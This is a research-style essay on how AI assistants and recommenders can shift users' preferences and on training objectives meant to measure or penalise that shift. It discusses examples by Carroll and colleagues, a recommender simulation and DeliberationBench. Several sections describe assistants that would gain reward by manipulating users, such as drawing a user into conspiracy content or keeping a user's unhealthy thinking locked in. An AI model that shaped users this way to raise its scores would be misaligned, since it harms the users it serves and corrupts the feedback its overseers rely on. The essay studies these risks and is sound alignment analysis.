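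Stored answers are only a sample of the service. Dana rates them without a deadline, and a single reply leaves out most of what happens in a long conversation or with an assistant that remembers her projects. A correct reply about tax rates in January may also be wrong by June, and Dana would be right to mark it down, so the requests should have answers that don't change.

### The earlier self's verdict on later service

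The company can collect the fourth score only if it already has the new version when Dana joins, because she has to score samples from that version before she gets used to anything. Otherwise the company has to estimate R_0(a_1) in one of two ways.

Dana's early ratings can be used to predict how she would have scored later answers by her original standard, so the first set should include different styles. Suppose that in month one she gave a careful answer with sources a 6, the same answer without sources a 3, and a brisk answer with sources an 8. Removing the sources lowered the score by three points, and brevity raised it by two. A brisk answer without sources, like the ones she gets in month three, should then score 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. This assumes that the effects simply add up. If missing sources bothered her more in brisk answers than in careful ones, the true score would be lower. The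 prediction also fails when the later service does something that nobody thought to include in the first set.

Early ratings of unfamiliar things may also be poor evidence. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* reports that patients said things like "I never knew that I could feel like this". They could not have rated that feeling before they had it. A new user who has never had an assistant catch a serious mistake in her work may likewise be unable to rate that kind of help. Hoeffler and Ariely found that people new to a kind of product often have no settled preferences.

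Alternatively, the company can estimate the score by showing the month-three answers to people who resemble the earlier Dana but have not used the assistant, and averaging their ratings. But these people are also rating in month three and may have used other assistants. Like Chatbot Arena's later newcomers, they may already be harsher than Dana was in month one.

### Novelty, boredom and noise

Reference answers work only if they stay the same, but rating them repeatedly can change how people see them. Dana may rate everything highly in her first week because the assistant is new to her. When the excitement wears off, her lower ratings will look like a stricter standard. Sébille and colleagues recommend more than two measurements in general, and here a third or fourth round would help show whether the ratings level off after an early drop or keep falling.

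By the fifth round she may be bored with the stored answers, or she may remember them. A patient in a study by Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues explained a then-test score by saying he would "stick with the '5' I've just chosen". A user who repeats a rating in this way will appear more stable than she is. She may also have found a mistake in a stored answer since the last round, which changes her view of that answer but perhaps not of any other.

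The health reviews offer little help with boredom, but a company could measure it by holding some answers back. Suppose it randomly divides 40 stored answers into two halves. Dana rates the first half in month one, and her ratings average 6.0. In month three she rates both halves, and her ratings average 6.6 for the answers she has seen before and 7.0 for the ones she hasn't. The rise from 6.0 to 7.0 estimates how much her standard changed, without the effect of repetition, and the gap of 0.4 is the effect of having seen the answers before. The halves may differ in quality by chance, so the company should divide the answers differently for each user and average the results.

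Noise in the ratings is probably the largest obstacle for a single user, since people can contradict themselves within minutes, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants did when they rated and ranked the same conversations. The company can estimate the noise by having Dana rate a few answers twice in one week, before her standard has had much time to change. If the differences between her two scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a one-point change on one answer could easily be noise. Averaged over 25 answers, the standard deviation falls to 1.5/√25 = 0.3 points, so a one-point change in the average is unlikely to be noise alone. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a bad mood can lower all 25 ratings together, so it would help to spread each round over several days.

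To find out whether the assistant changed Dana's standard, the company would also need ratings from people who did not use it.

### Use on language models

The closest use of these methods on language models appears to be *Rating the Raters* (2026), in which the raters are language models. The researchers used Rasch measurement theory, a family of statistical models that separates properties of the questions from properties of what people are rating. They first analysed human ratings of hateful online comments to work out how hateful each comment was and how readily people agreed with each question about it. They then held these values fixed and fitted the remaining parameters to language models' ratings, which placed the models on a scale set by people.

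The comments serve the same purpose as vignettes because they stay the same while the raters differ. A company could treat Dana in month one and Dana in month three as two raters of the same stored answers, and estimate how much stricter or more lenient the second is. A single number for strictness would capture recalibration but miss the change that reversed her preference. To capture that change, the company would have to estimate her response to careful and brisk answers separately.

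## Should the user as they were before the assistant be the judge?

If an assistant can raise its score by changing the user, a developer could refuse to count the changed user's scores. The company records Dana's standard, θ_0, before she first uses the assistant, and scores every later reply by that record. Williams-Ceci and colleagues used a *pre-interaction baseline* of this kind to measure influence, but here it becomes the target of training. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective:

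U_IR = Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Scoring by the user's original standard differs from real-time scoring only in replacing θ_t with θ_0. This is appealing because an assistant seems to gain nothing by changing the user's standard if the changed standard isn't used for scoring. The method works for Bob. His original standard gives −100 to every conspiracy item, whatever he might come to think later, so exposure scores −100H and leaving him alone scores 10H. Exposure therefore scores lower at every horizon. The method would also settle how to read Dana's scores. By her month-one standard, the new service is worth 5 and the old one 6, so the service got worse.

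But the programming student had the same ratings as Dana. By her original standard, a ready-made program is worth 6 and a patient explanation 5, so a tutor trained on her record would keep giving her finished programs.

### Making the record

The simplest record is a list of stated goals, such as "keep answers short" or "always give sources". Goals like these seem to last, as Kirk and colleagues found, but they don't settle how to judge most replies, and people apply them loosely.

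Ratings of sample answers come closer to the standard a person applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a way to collect them on a person's own requests. Participants ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts that extracted 100 recent requests. For each request, a current model wrote one answer using personal information about the participant and one without it. The researchers kept 15 pairs in which that information made a substantial difference, and participants rated which answer they preferred on a five-point scale. This method would suit someone switching assistants, but someone who has never used an assistant has no past requests to draw on.

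A company also needs scores for replies that the user never rated, so it would fit a preference model to her choices. The usual form is

P(user prefers a to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)),

where σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The company adjusts R until it fits the recorded choices, then freezes it and trains the assistant on it. Freezing the model also freezes its errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model that learned from some participants' choices predicted 72.8% of other participants' clear preferences. That was much better than existing reward models (58.8%), but still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

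### How much of the record is a standard?

People's choices between AI answers are not very stable, even over a few days. In the same project, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it only slightly better.

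Suppose a person prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time. Two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. By this estimate, about one recorded choice in five goes against the person's preference. The estimate is rough because it is based on ten people and assumes that nobody's preference changed in three days.

Some recorded answers may reflect no leaning at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same participant had rated in PRISM, the 2023 survey behind *PRISM-X*. In 136 of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no real opinion but must answer. They distinguish it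 from a constructed preference, as when a participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader had in mind.

Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the shares don't apply to ratings in general. Such cases still matter for a frozen record, because training on the greeting would fit the assistant to an answer given by chance. A company could ask each question twice before freezing the record and keep only the answers that agree. That would shorten the record, and might leave very little for a new user.

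The company would also find it difficult to record users' preferences early enough. Many people who sign up for an assistant today have already used others, which may have changed their preferences before the company records them. People who joined Chatbot Arena later were already harsher at their first recorded vote.

### Alice and Charlie

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. In their example, a developer had trained the assistant on her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

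This is the best case for the frozen record. The soothing fails by Alice's first standard, and an assistant trained on that standard would refuse the order. But it would also refuse if her doctor had told her that morning that her test results were normal, or if she had thought it over for a year and decided she cared more about eating what she liked than about a long life. The same request can come from a craving, new information, a change of heart or months of soothing, and the frozen record gives no way to tell them apart.

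Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot. The developer learns his preferences at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and trains the chatbot to score well by those preferences over long simulated conversations. The chatbot would then probably encourage the unhealthy thoughts, even if Charlie would eventually have questioned them. This is *lock-in*, which means holding a user to an earlier standard that they would otherwise have outgrown. The term comes from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person.

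Alice can at least complain that her assistant ignores a change that has already happened, but Charlie's chatbot may prevent the change, so he may never see anything to complain about. If the company records Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, and he later loses interest by chance, the highest-scoring policy is to reverse that change by drawing him back in.

A developer could forbid the chatbot from encouraging harmful thoughts, regardless of what Charlie's record contains. That seems right, but it means someone other than Charlie's earlier self decides what counts as harm.

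### How a frozen standard can still reward influence

Carroll and colleagues adapted a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a user, also named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He won't pursue it on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would be averse to that life.

By Derek's first standard, a life of poetry scores highly, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep encouraging him permanently. This changes his standard, and by the new one he scores each further month as a poet at −10. If his ambitious self would have scored each month at +10, the company's total after a year, which uses the first standard, is 120 points despite Derek's negative scores. Carroll and colleagues note that it is easy to construct examples in which the gap between the old and new standards' scores is arbitrarily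 large.

The assistant gains from the poetry, and Derek's change of heart comes with it but adds nothing to the score. This still counts as an influence incentive under their broad definition, because every highest-scoring policy changes him. The clickbait example works the same way. Clickbait always scores highest when judged by the preferences the reader had while still trusting, and the loss of trust that follows never lowers the score.

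An assistant trained on Derek's first standard would keep helping him become a poet even once he was miserable, when a friend would probably stop. One could defend the assistant because Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and people often help their friends through difficult ambitions.

The cooking game, in which doing a job makes the player like it, shows a more direct incentive. Suppose she likes only delivering plates at first. After finding nothing to do in the far corner of the kitchen, she decides to carry an onion on her way back. If she does, she will start to like onions and deliver fewer plates. The robot is scored by her recorded initial preferences, which reward plates, so it scores best by blocking her from the onion.

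This undermines the argument for the proposal. Her later standard no longer determines the score directly, but it still affects the score by determining what she does. The same could happen with an assistant. Suppose long discussions of chess score highly based on a user's record, and she is becoming interested in painting. If she switches, she will have fewer conversations about chess, so steering her back would raise the total score.

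### When it is reasonable to bind oneself

People sometimes want their earlier wishes to override their later ones. In Homer's story, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists use a similar arrangement called a self-binding directive. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, people with bipolar disorder may spend a lot of money during a manic episode and regret it afterwards. While they are able to consent, they can write a directive asking to be admitted to a psychiatric ward against their will if, say, a partner notices behaviour described in it.

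In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) defend Ulysses contracts for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. One of their arguments is that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment but less competent than when she signed. Alice's wanting a burger is no sign of incompetence, so her case is closer to the one in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008), where the person is fully entitled to refuse at the later date.

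Under the test in *Binding the Self* (2023), a person's earlier will has authority only if it expresses the values she still holds more accurately than her later will does. The test does not depend on her competence. The assistant should refuse to order the food if Alice still cares about her health and is simply hungry, but should order it if she has come to value other things more.

The test seems right for people, but it has a weakness when the other party can change the person's values. After months of soothing, Alice may truly no longer care about her health, and the test would then release the assistant from its promise. Odysseus's sailors, by contrast, had wax in their ears and no reason to want him to change his mind. Asking Alice afterwards whether she was glad the assistant refused has a similar problem, since that amounts to final scoring.

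Another question is when the binding should end. An article in Synapsis (2023), a health humanities journal, discusses when the sailors should start following Odysseus's orders again. Unlike a psychiatric directive, which covers particular circumstances the patient chose, a frozen standard covers everything, has no end date, and applies to people who never asked for it. A reasonable version for assistants would be much narrower. Alice could ask the assistant to refuse her fast food requests for three months, with a two-day wait before any cancellation takes effect. A craving would usually pass in that time, while good news from her doctor would still be a reason to cancel on the third day.

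### How quickly a record goes out of date

Some parts of a record of a user's preferences go out of date faster than others. *Constructive Alignment* separates momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and broad values. Wants can change within hours, as hunger does, and they change as a choice gets closer. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both options are far off, then take the worse one once it is immediately available. Broad values are much steadier, though priorities still shift with age, for example from novelty and social approval in adolescence towards close relationships later in life.

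Choosing also changes preferences. After picking one option, people tend to value it more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. A record of a new user's preferences should therefore go out of date fastest, because her preferences are the weakest and her first weeks of choices will settle many of them. Answering the questions used to make the record may also settle some.

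The follow-up to PRISM and the Chatbot Arena votes together suggest that people's general wishes for AI answers can last for years, while the quality they accept changes within months. A company could keep relying on Dana's wish for sources for a long time and still need to update how good an answer must be to earn a 6.

### Does renewing the record help?

The obvious fix is to record the user's preferences again at intervals. Carroll and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which the assistant updates its record at every step and plans ahead using the user's current preferences.

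| User | Record never renewed | Record renewed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, before any conspiracy content | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, already a conspiracy theorist | Shows him conspiracies, even if he loses interest | Shows him conspiracies for as long as he wants them |
| Derek | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there | Pushes him into poetry, but stops once he is unhappy |
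| Trusting reader | Sends clickbait every time | Sends clickbait until she loses trust, then ordinary news |

Renewal helps users who come to dislike what happened to them. Derek gets out, but only after the assistant has pushed him in. Renewal does nothing for Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, since he will ask for more at each renewal. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about periodic retraining in general.

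Renewal at every step is also safer than real-time scoring, because the assistant never counts the higher scores that a changed user would give. But this protection is easy to lose. Suppose the company renews Bob's record after two steps and trains the assistant on its total score over six. Showing him conspiracies scores −100 twice and then +100 four times, for a total of 200, while leaving him alone totals 60. Renewing the record to respect Bob's present wishes has therefore restored the assistant's incentive to change them.

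Keeping the old record next to the new one would help the company notice what happened to Bob, because the two would differ. It would not help with Charlie. If the chatbot has kept him from questioning his unhealthy thoughts, he will endorse them again at every renewal, and his records will match.

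## Can we estimate what the user would have wanted without the assistant?

To see how the chatbot has changed Charlie, the company would need to know what he would be like now if he had not used it. That version of Charlie is his *counterfactual self*. Unlike the frozen record, the counterfactual self keeps changing, because he still gets older, changes jobs and argues with his friends.

A counterfactual self whom the assistant never influenced is a better judge than the user's earlier self, because people's preferences also change for other reasons. If Alice wants fast food because her doctor has given her good news, her counterfactual self heard the same news and would want it too. If she wants it because the assistant has spent months soothing her worries, her counterfactual self would still have those worries and want the assistant to refuse.

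The counterfactual self also divides Dana's change of standard into two parts. Write R_N for scores by the standard she would have had in month three without the assistant. Suppose R_N(a_1) = 6, because a new job has left her less time to read. Her rise from 6 to 8 then consists of:

- a change in service, by her earlier standard: R_0(a_1) − R_0(a_0) = 5 − 6 = −1
- a natural shift: R_N(a_1) − R_0(a_1) = 6 − 5 = +1
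- influence: R_1(a_1) − R_N(a_1) = 8 − 6 = +2

The company can never collect the 6, because the Dana who would give that score does not exist.

### Scoring by the natural path, or forbidding any departure from it

Carroll and colleagues base two training objectives on P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the probability of each path the user's standard could take if the assistant did nothing.

Natural-shifts scoring judges each action by the standards the user might have had at that moment without the assistant:

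Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The inner sum averages the scores from all the possible counterfactual selves, weighted by their probability. This helps Charlie because, if he would have started to doubt his unhealthy thoughts in month four without the chatbot, the chatbot stops earning points for encouraging them then.

Using the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant does not help him. He would never have tried poetry on his own, so he would still have the ambition and rate each month of poetry at +10, and the assistant would still gain by keeping him at it. Clickbait also still scores highest, because a reader who had never seen any would be trusting enough to give it an 8.

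Averaging over possible selves also causes problems. Suppose that, without the assistant, Bob's friend would have had a 40% chance of converting him to conspiracy theories by next month. Showing Bob conspiracy content next month then scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and leaving him alone scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The assistant therefore shows him conspiracies, although he would probably have hated them. It does so even if the real Bob has laughed at his friend's stories, because the formula doesn't include his actual standard.

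The alternative is to forbid influence. The assistant maximises the user's real-time scores, but only among policies that satisfy P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop), so the user's standard must develop exactly as it would have without the assistant. This protects Bob and Derek. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this rule leads the assistant to do nothing. An AI personal trainer could not nudge Diana off the couch, because she would come to like being nudged. Real conversations nearly always change people a little, so a company would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, which the formula doesn't specify.

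Neither objective rewards an assistant for helping people improve more than they would have without it. Without a tutor, the programming student might have gone on preferring finished programs. A tutor scored by the preferences he would have had in that case gains nothing by explaining, and a tutor under the constraint must not teach him to value explanations.

### A recommender that pays for changing its users

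A softer approach charges the system for influence instead of forbidding it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked this out for recommenders, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Their method estimates a counterfactual self for each user as follows:

1. Describe a user's preferences and each item, such as a video, as lists of numbers. The value of item x to a user with preferences u is u·x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. She sees a list of items and picks one with a probability proportional to e^(β u·x), where β sets how consistently she picks what she values. If β is 1, she picks an item worth 2 over an item worth 1 about 73% of the time.
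2. Train a neural network on past lists and picks. It estimates what each user will prefer next and turns the estimate into a prediction of her next pick. Nobody has to observe her preferences, because the picks show whether the predictions were good.
3. Simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a list, the network simulates a pick and adds it to her history, and the cycle repeats. Many runs give a spread of possible futures.
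4. Do the same with a recommender that shows random lists. The resulting path stands in for the natural one.

Ideally, the natural path would be that of a user who knew about all the available content and fully controlled how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so the researchers used random lists instead, which at least remove the recommender's choices.

They then measured how far a recommender moves its users from that path. If x_t is the item a user picks at step t, u_t her preferences under the recommender and u_t^N her preferences on the natural path, the distance is

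D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^N].

This is the expected gap between how much she values her picks now and how much her counterfactual self would have valued them, added up over time. It corresponds to the +2 in Dana's sum. The researchers computed a similar distance from each user's initial preferences and subtracted both distances from engagement during training. With the weights they used, this is equivalent to scoring every pick by the user's present, initial and natural preferences and averaging the three scores. If the scores are r, r_0 and r_N, then r − ⅓(r − r_0) − ⅓(r − r_N) = ⅓(r + r_0 + r_N).

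The measure penalises a shift only if it makes the user like the recommender's choices more, so it misses a shift like Derek's. He values his months of poetry at −10 and his counterfactual self values them at +10, so the distance is −20 a month. His three selves' scores add up to −10 + 10 + 10 = +10 a month. If all three score being left alone at 0, the penalised system still pushes him into poetry.

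### What happened in the simulation

Nobody can see real users' preferences, so the researchers tested the method on invented users. These followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that will be easy to satisfy, given what they expect to see. In some regions of the preference space users also chose more predictably, which gave a recommender something to gain by moving them there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. They also trained recommenders directly on the invented users, and scored the results by the users' true preferences:

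| Users' picks, scored by | One step ahead | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty pleased its users most, but only after shifting their preferences toward its choices. Under the preferences they would have had without its influence, users would have given the same picks a negative score. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer both to where they started and to how they would have developed naturally. The penalized recommender got 8% less engagement than the one that looked one step ahead, a loss Carroll and colleagues can fairly call slight, but 30% less than the one that planned ahead without a penalty.

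The higher total is weak evidence for the method, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total. A harder test is whether the method works without access to users' true preferences. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender only on the network's simulated users, its true total was 15.52, nearly as good as 16.05. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated that the counterfactual selves would give the unpenalised planner's picks +2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommenders well above the unpenalised ones, so a company could have used it to choose between them, but not to decide whether a recommender was harmless.

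These results depend on users the researchers designed, in a setting chosen because a recommender would have an incentive to manipulate people there. The researchers expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what is available, and learning such preferences would take far more data.

Later work has mostly treated the method as a starting point. In 2024, Carroll and two of his co-authors listed the 2022 approach under natural-shifts scoring, with the failures described above. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts learning preference changes from data with borrowing models from psychology or from research on how opinions spread. It also mentions a 2023 method by Wang and others that learns what shapes users' preferences but concentrates on causes outside the recommender. An estimate of the natural path needs to include such causes. The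 random reference does not carry over to assistants. A recommender can draw random items from its catalogue, but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless, and people would stop using it.

### Comparing a chatbot with a room full of people

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different reference for opinions on public policy. It tests whether talking to an AI changes people's views in the way that a *deliberative poll* does. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens state their opinions on a set of proposals. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question a panel of experts and state their opinions again.

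The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in all, on 65 proposals about taxes and benefits, voting, energy, and how chatbots should behave. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals on one of the 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked with an AI model, and rated the proposals again. Each person talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of chatting with an AI. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

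Opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. Some of that is ordinary variation, since people rarely give the same answers twice. The main result is that support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the AI conversations as in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the researchers found no evidence of it among people who talked about travel.

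This kind of association doesn't reflect the size of the changes. If three proposals moved by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.5 in the polls and by +0.4, +0.08 and −0.2 after the AI conversations, the correlation would be perfect, even though the AI's effect was only 40% as large. The association also doesn't show whether people came to disagree more or less. If four people start at 4, 4, 6 and 6, a poll might move them to 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a chatbot to 3, 5, 6 and 8. The average rises by half a point in both cases, but the poll narrows the range while the chatbot widens it.

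Something like this seems to have happened. On the US policy questions, the polls reduced the standard deviation of people's opinions by 0.13, while the AI conversations increased it by 0.11. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink measurably after the conversations. The evidence that AI increased polarisation is weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce it, because the increase in spread did not differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

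A deliberative poll estimates what people would think after a process that the researchers consider legitimate, not what the user would have thought without the assistant, since hardly anyone would have spent the time in a discussion group. The researchers chose this deliberately. In a separate article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt argue that rewarding a model for leaving opinions alone might lead it to prevent changes that users want. They also advise against training a model to match the polls, because it could move people in the same direction with faulty arguments, and on some questions it might inform people better than the poll did. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers had to leave out immigration.

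DeliberationBench cannot show whether the change in participants' opinions affected their satisfaction scores, because they rated the conversation only once, at the end. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable and gave GPT-5 significantly lower marks on most of these qualities, yet the six models changed opinions by similar amounts. The ratings would therefore not have helped a company identify its most influential model.

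The chatbot questions come closest to the user's standard, because they cover whether chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default and how human they should seem. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot changed people's views on how chatbots ought to behave, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu's finding about stated priorities suggests that it may not have changed how they would rate an actual reply.

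### What should stand in for "no assistant"?

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice, and they advise developers to be especially cautious about influence where it is hardest to define. It is hard to define for an assistant because people who don't use one turn to colleagues or search engines, which also change their preferences. Writing alone was a sensible comparison for the short essays in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, but it would not be for a year of assistant use.

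We could also compare the assistant with a plainer one. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used a plain assistant to test software that decides whether a user has really changed her mind. Forty people had four to six sessions over two to three weeks with the same assistant, a small open model that did not personalise its replies between sessions. After each session, they reviewed every preference the software had extracted and marked it as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or wrong. The researchers then replayed the same fixed histories to each system under comparison, so none of those systems could have influenced the histories.

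Participants also rated pairs of the systems' replies without knowing which system had produced each one. Scores like these resemble R_N(a), with the plain assistant in place of no assistant, because the rated systems had not shaped the raters' standards. A company could collect them at little cost. But the experiment could not measure the plain assistant's influence, since everyone used it, and a fixed conversation history cannot show how a user would have responded to a different system.

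*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which examines how conversations with language models temporarily shift people's value priorities, cites earlier evidence that a model told to stay neutral can still change preferences in a short exchange. The paper's own comparison group read a fixed AI-written response to each dilemma and could not reply. This separates the effect of the conversation from that of reading AI text, but the text itself may have influenced both groups.

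| Reference | What the difference measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The whole effect of having one | What people would use instead |
| Conversation about something else | The effect of discussing the topic | The effect of using an assistant at all |
| Fixed AI text | The effect of the exchange | The effect of the text |
| Neutral assistant | The effect of one design compared with another | Influence that both designs share |
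| Random choices | The effect of the system's selection | The effect of random content |
| Group that deliberates | The gap from a process people may trust | What the user would actually have thought |

The choice of comparison group can change the estimate a lot. Suppose similar groups of people rate, after a month, how willing they are to take personal problems to an AI, from 0 to 100. The average is 58 for people with the company's assistant, 52 for those with a neutral assistant, 45 for those with a search engine and 40 for those with none of these. The company's estimated influence is then 6, 13 or 18 points, depending on which of the other groups is used for comparison. A company that wanted to report a small influence would choose the neutral assistant, and could do so without saying anything false.

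The most serious gap is influence that all assistants share. If Hewitt and colleagues had compared the models only with one another, they would have found almost no influence, because the differences between models were small. Comparison with the travel group showed that all the models had influenced people.

For someone deciding whether to use an assistant, the best comparison is probably with what she would use otherwise. A developer choosing between two versions can compare them directly, but the result doesn't measure the influence of assistants in general.

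### Groups have averages, but Dana has only one life

Random assignment solves only part of the problem, because the control group shows how preferences shift on average without the assistant, but not how any particular person's would have changed.

Suppose half of the people without the assistant rate a stored reply 5 and the other half rate it 7, and the ratings of people with the assistant split the same way. We would see these scores whether the assistant had changed nobody's rating or had turned every 5 into a 7 and every 7 into a 5.

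Earlier ratings narrow the range. Between months one and three, Dana's score for the brisk service rose from 5 to 8. Suppose similar people without the assistant raised their scores by one point on average, with individual changes ranging from a one-point drop to a three-point rise. The best estimate of the assistant's influence on Dana is then two points, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to four. Doctors can sometimes measure a treatment's effect on one patient by alternating it with a placebo. That works when the effect wears off between rounds, but a lasting change in a user's standards would carry over into the months without the assistant.

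*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) similarly distinguishes interventional measures, which concern what a system causes, from counterfactual ones, which concern what would have happened to a given user if things had gone differently. Natural-shifts scoring needs counterfactual measures because it judges each reply to Dana by the standard she herself would have had. Training on the group average would treat her as typical, but she might be someone whose standard would have moved the other way.

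The 2022 method predicts a separate natural path for each user from other people's histories, but nobody can check the prediction for any one person. A company could check the predictions for a whole group by simulating the users in a randomised control group and comparing the simulated average with the real one. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan something similar for new AI models. Simulated users would screen each release, and a human experiment would follow only if the results looked unusual. The simulation would then have to be most accurate for new models, about which it has the least data.

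### When nobody is left without an assistant

Random assignment also requires people whom an assistant has not already influenced, and they are becoming rare. Of the 530 people whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed again, 19.4% (about 103) had never used a language model in 2023, and only 2.1% (about 11) still had not in 2025. Over three-quarters had increased their use, and 4.0% had reduced it.

We can't use the remaining non-users to estimate what everyone else would have wanted. Someone who has avoided assistants until now may distrust them or do work they don't help with much, so her standard would probably have developed differently from Dana's even if Dana had never used one. Assistants also influence her indirectly, since she reads articles written with them and works with colleagues who use them.

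A company could pay some users to stop using the assistant for a month, but that wouldn't restore the preferences they would have had if they had never used it. If Dana has learned to expect instant minutes of every meeting, she will still expect them in the first week without the assistant, and may value it more because she misses it. The experiment would measure how quickly a change in preferences fades and how people react to losing a tool. If the change is permanent, people who stop and people who continue would give the same ratings, and the company might wrongly conclude that the assistant had never influenced them.

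A company has a better opportunity to make this estimate when it releases a new product. It can randomly delay a feature, such as memory of past conversations, for some users and compare the two groups until everyone has it. This measures the influence of that feature but not of earlier assistants, which will already have helped form the standards of both groups over the years.

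## Which changes in a user's preferences are acceptable?

Even if the company could measure exactly how much its assistant had changed Dana's preferences, it would still have to decide which changes to allow. A target of zero change would be wrong, because a year of tutoring should change a student's idea of a good essay.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often can't say what they want until an agent has taught them something. A beginner shopping for hiking boots can give her size and budget, but she can't say how deep the treads should be if she doesn't know that tread depth affects which ground she can walk on safely. Asking her again won't help.

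### Preferences that need teaching

Their model, CoPref, assumes that the user is looking for a target item, x*, such as the boots that would suit her best. Items have a set of features, F, and her preferred value for each feature is the value that the target has. At turn t of the conversation, however, she has formed preferences about only some of the features, and this subset is her *preference state*, S_t. Earlier models mostly assume that S_t = F, so that the user can answer any question. In CoPref, S_t starts small and grows only when the agent does something that suits the feature:

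| Type of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | Seeing examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

The researchers tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The same feature could be of different types for different people, and gender was the only one that all participants treated alike. The study was small and counted any written answer as a preference. It shows that help enables people to answer, but not that their answers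 would last.

The CoShop benchmark uses simulated shoppers based on real customers. For an average item of clothing, the shopper starts with preferences on 4 of the 37 relevant features. An agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper picks the target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences, but 27.6% of the time with CoPref shoppers. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could bring out every preference, but 27.7% of the time when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

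None of the five models volunteered technical explanations. Shoppers also sometimes failed to recognise good recommendations. GPT-5.2 included the target among its five clothing recommendations in 65% of cases, but shoppers picked it in only 56%. When the researchers replaced the agents' partial descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better, but the result supports the claim that an agent can serve a user badly by teaching her too little.

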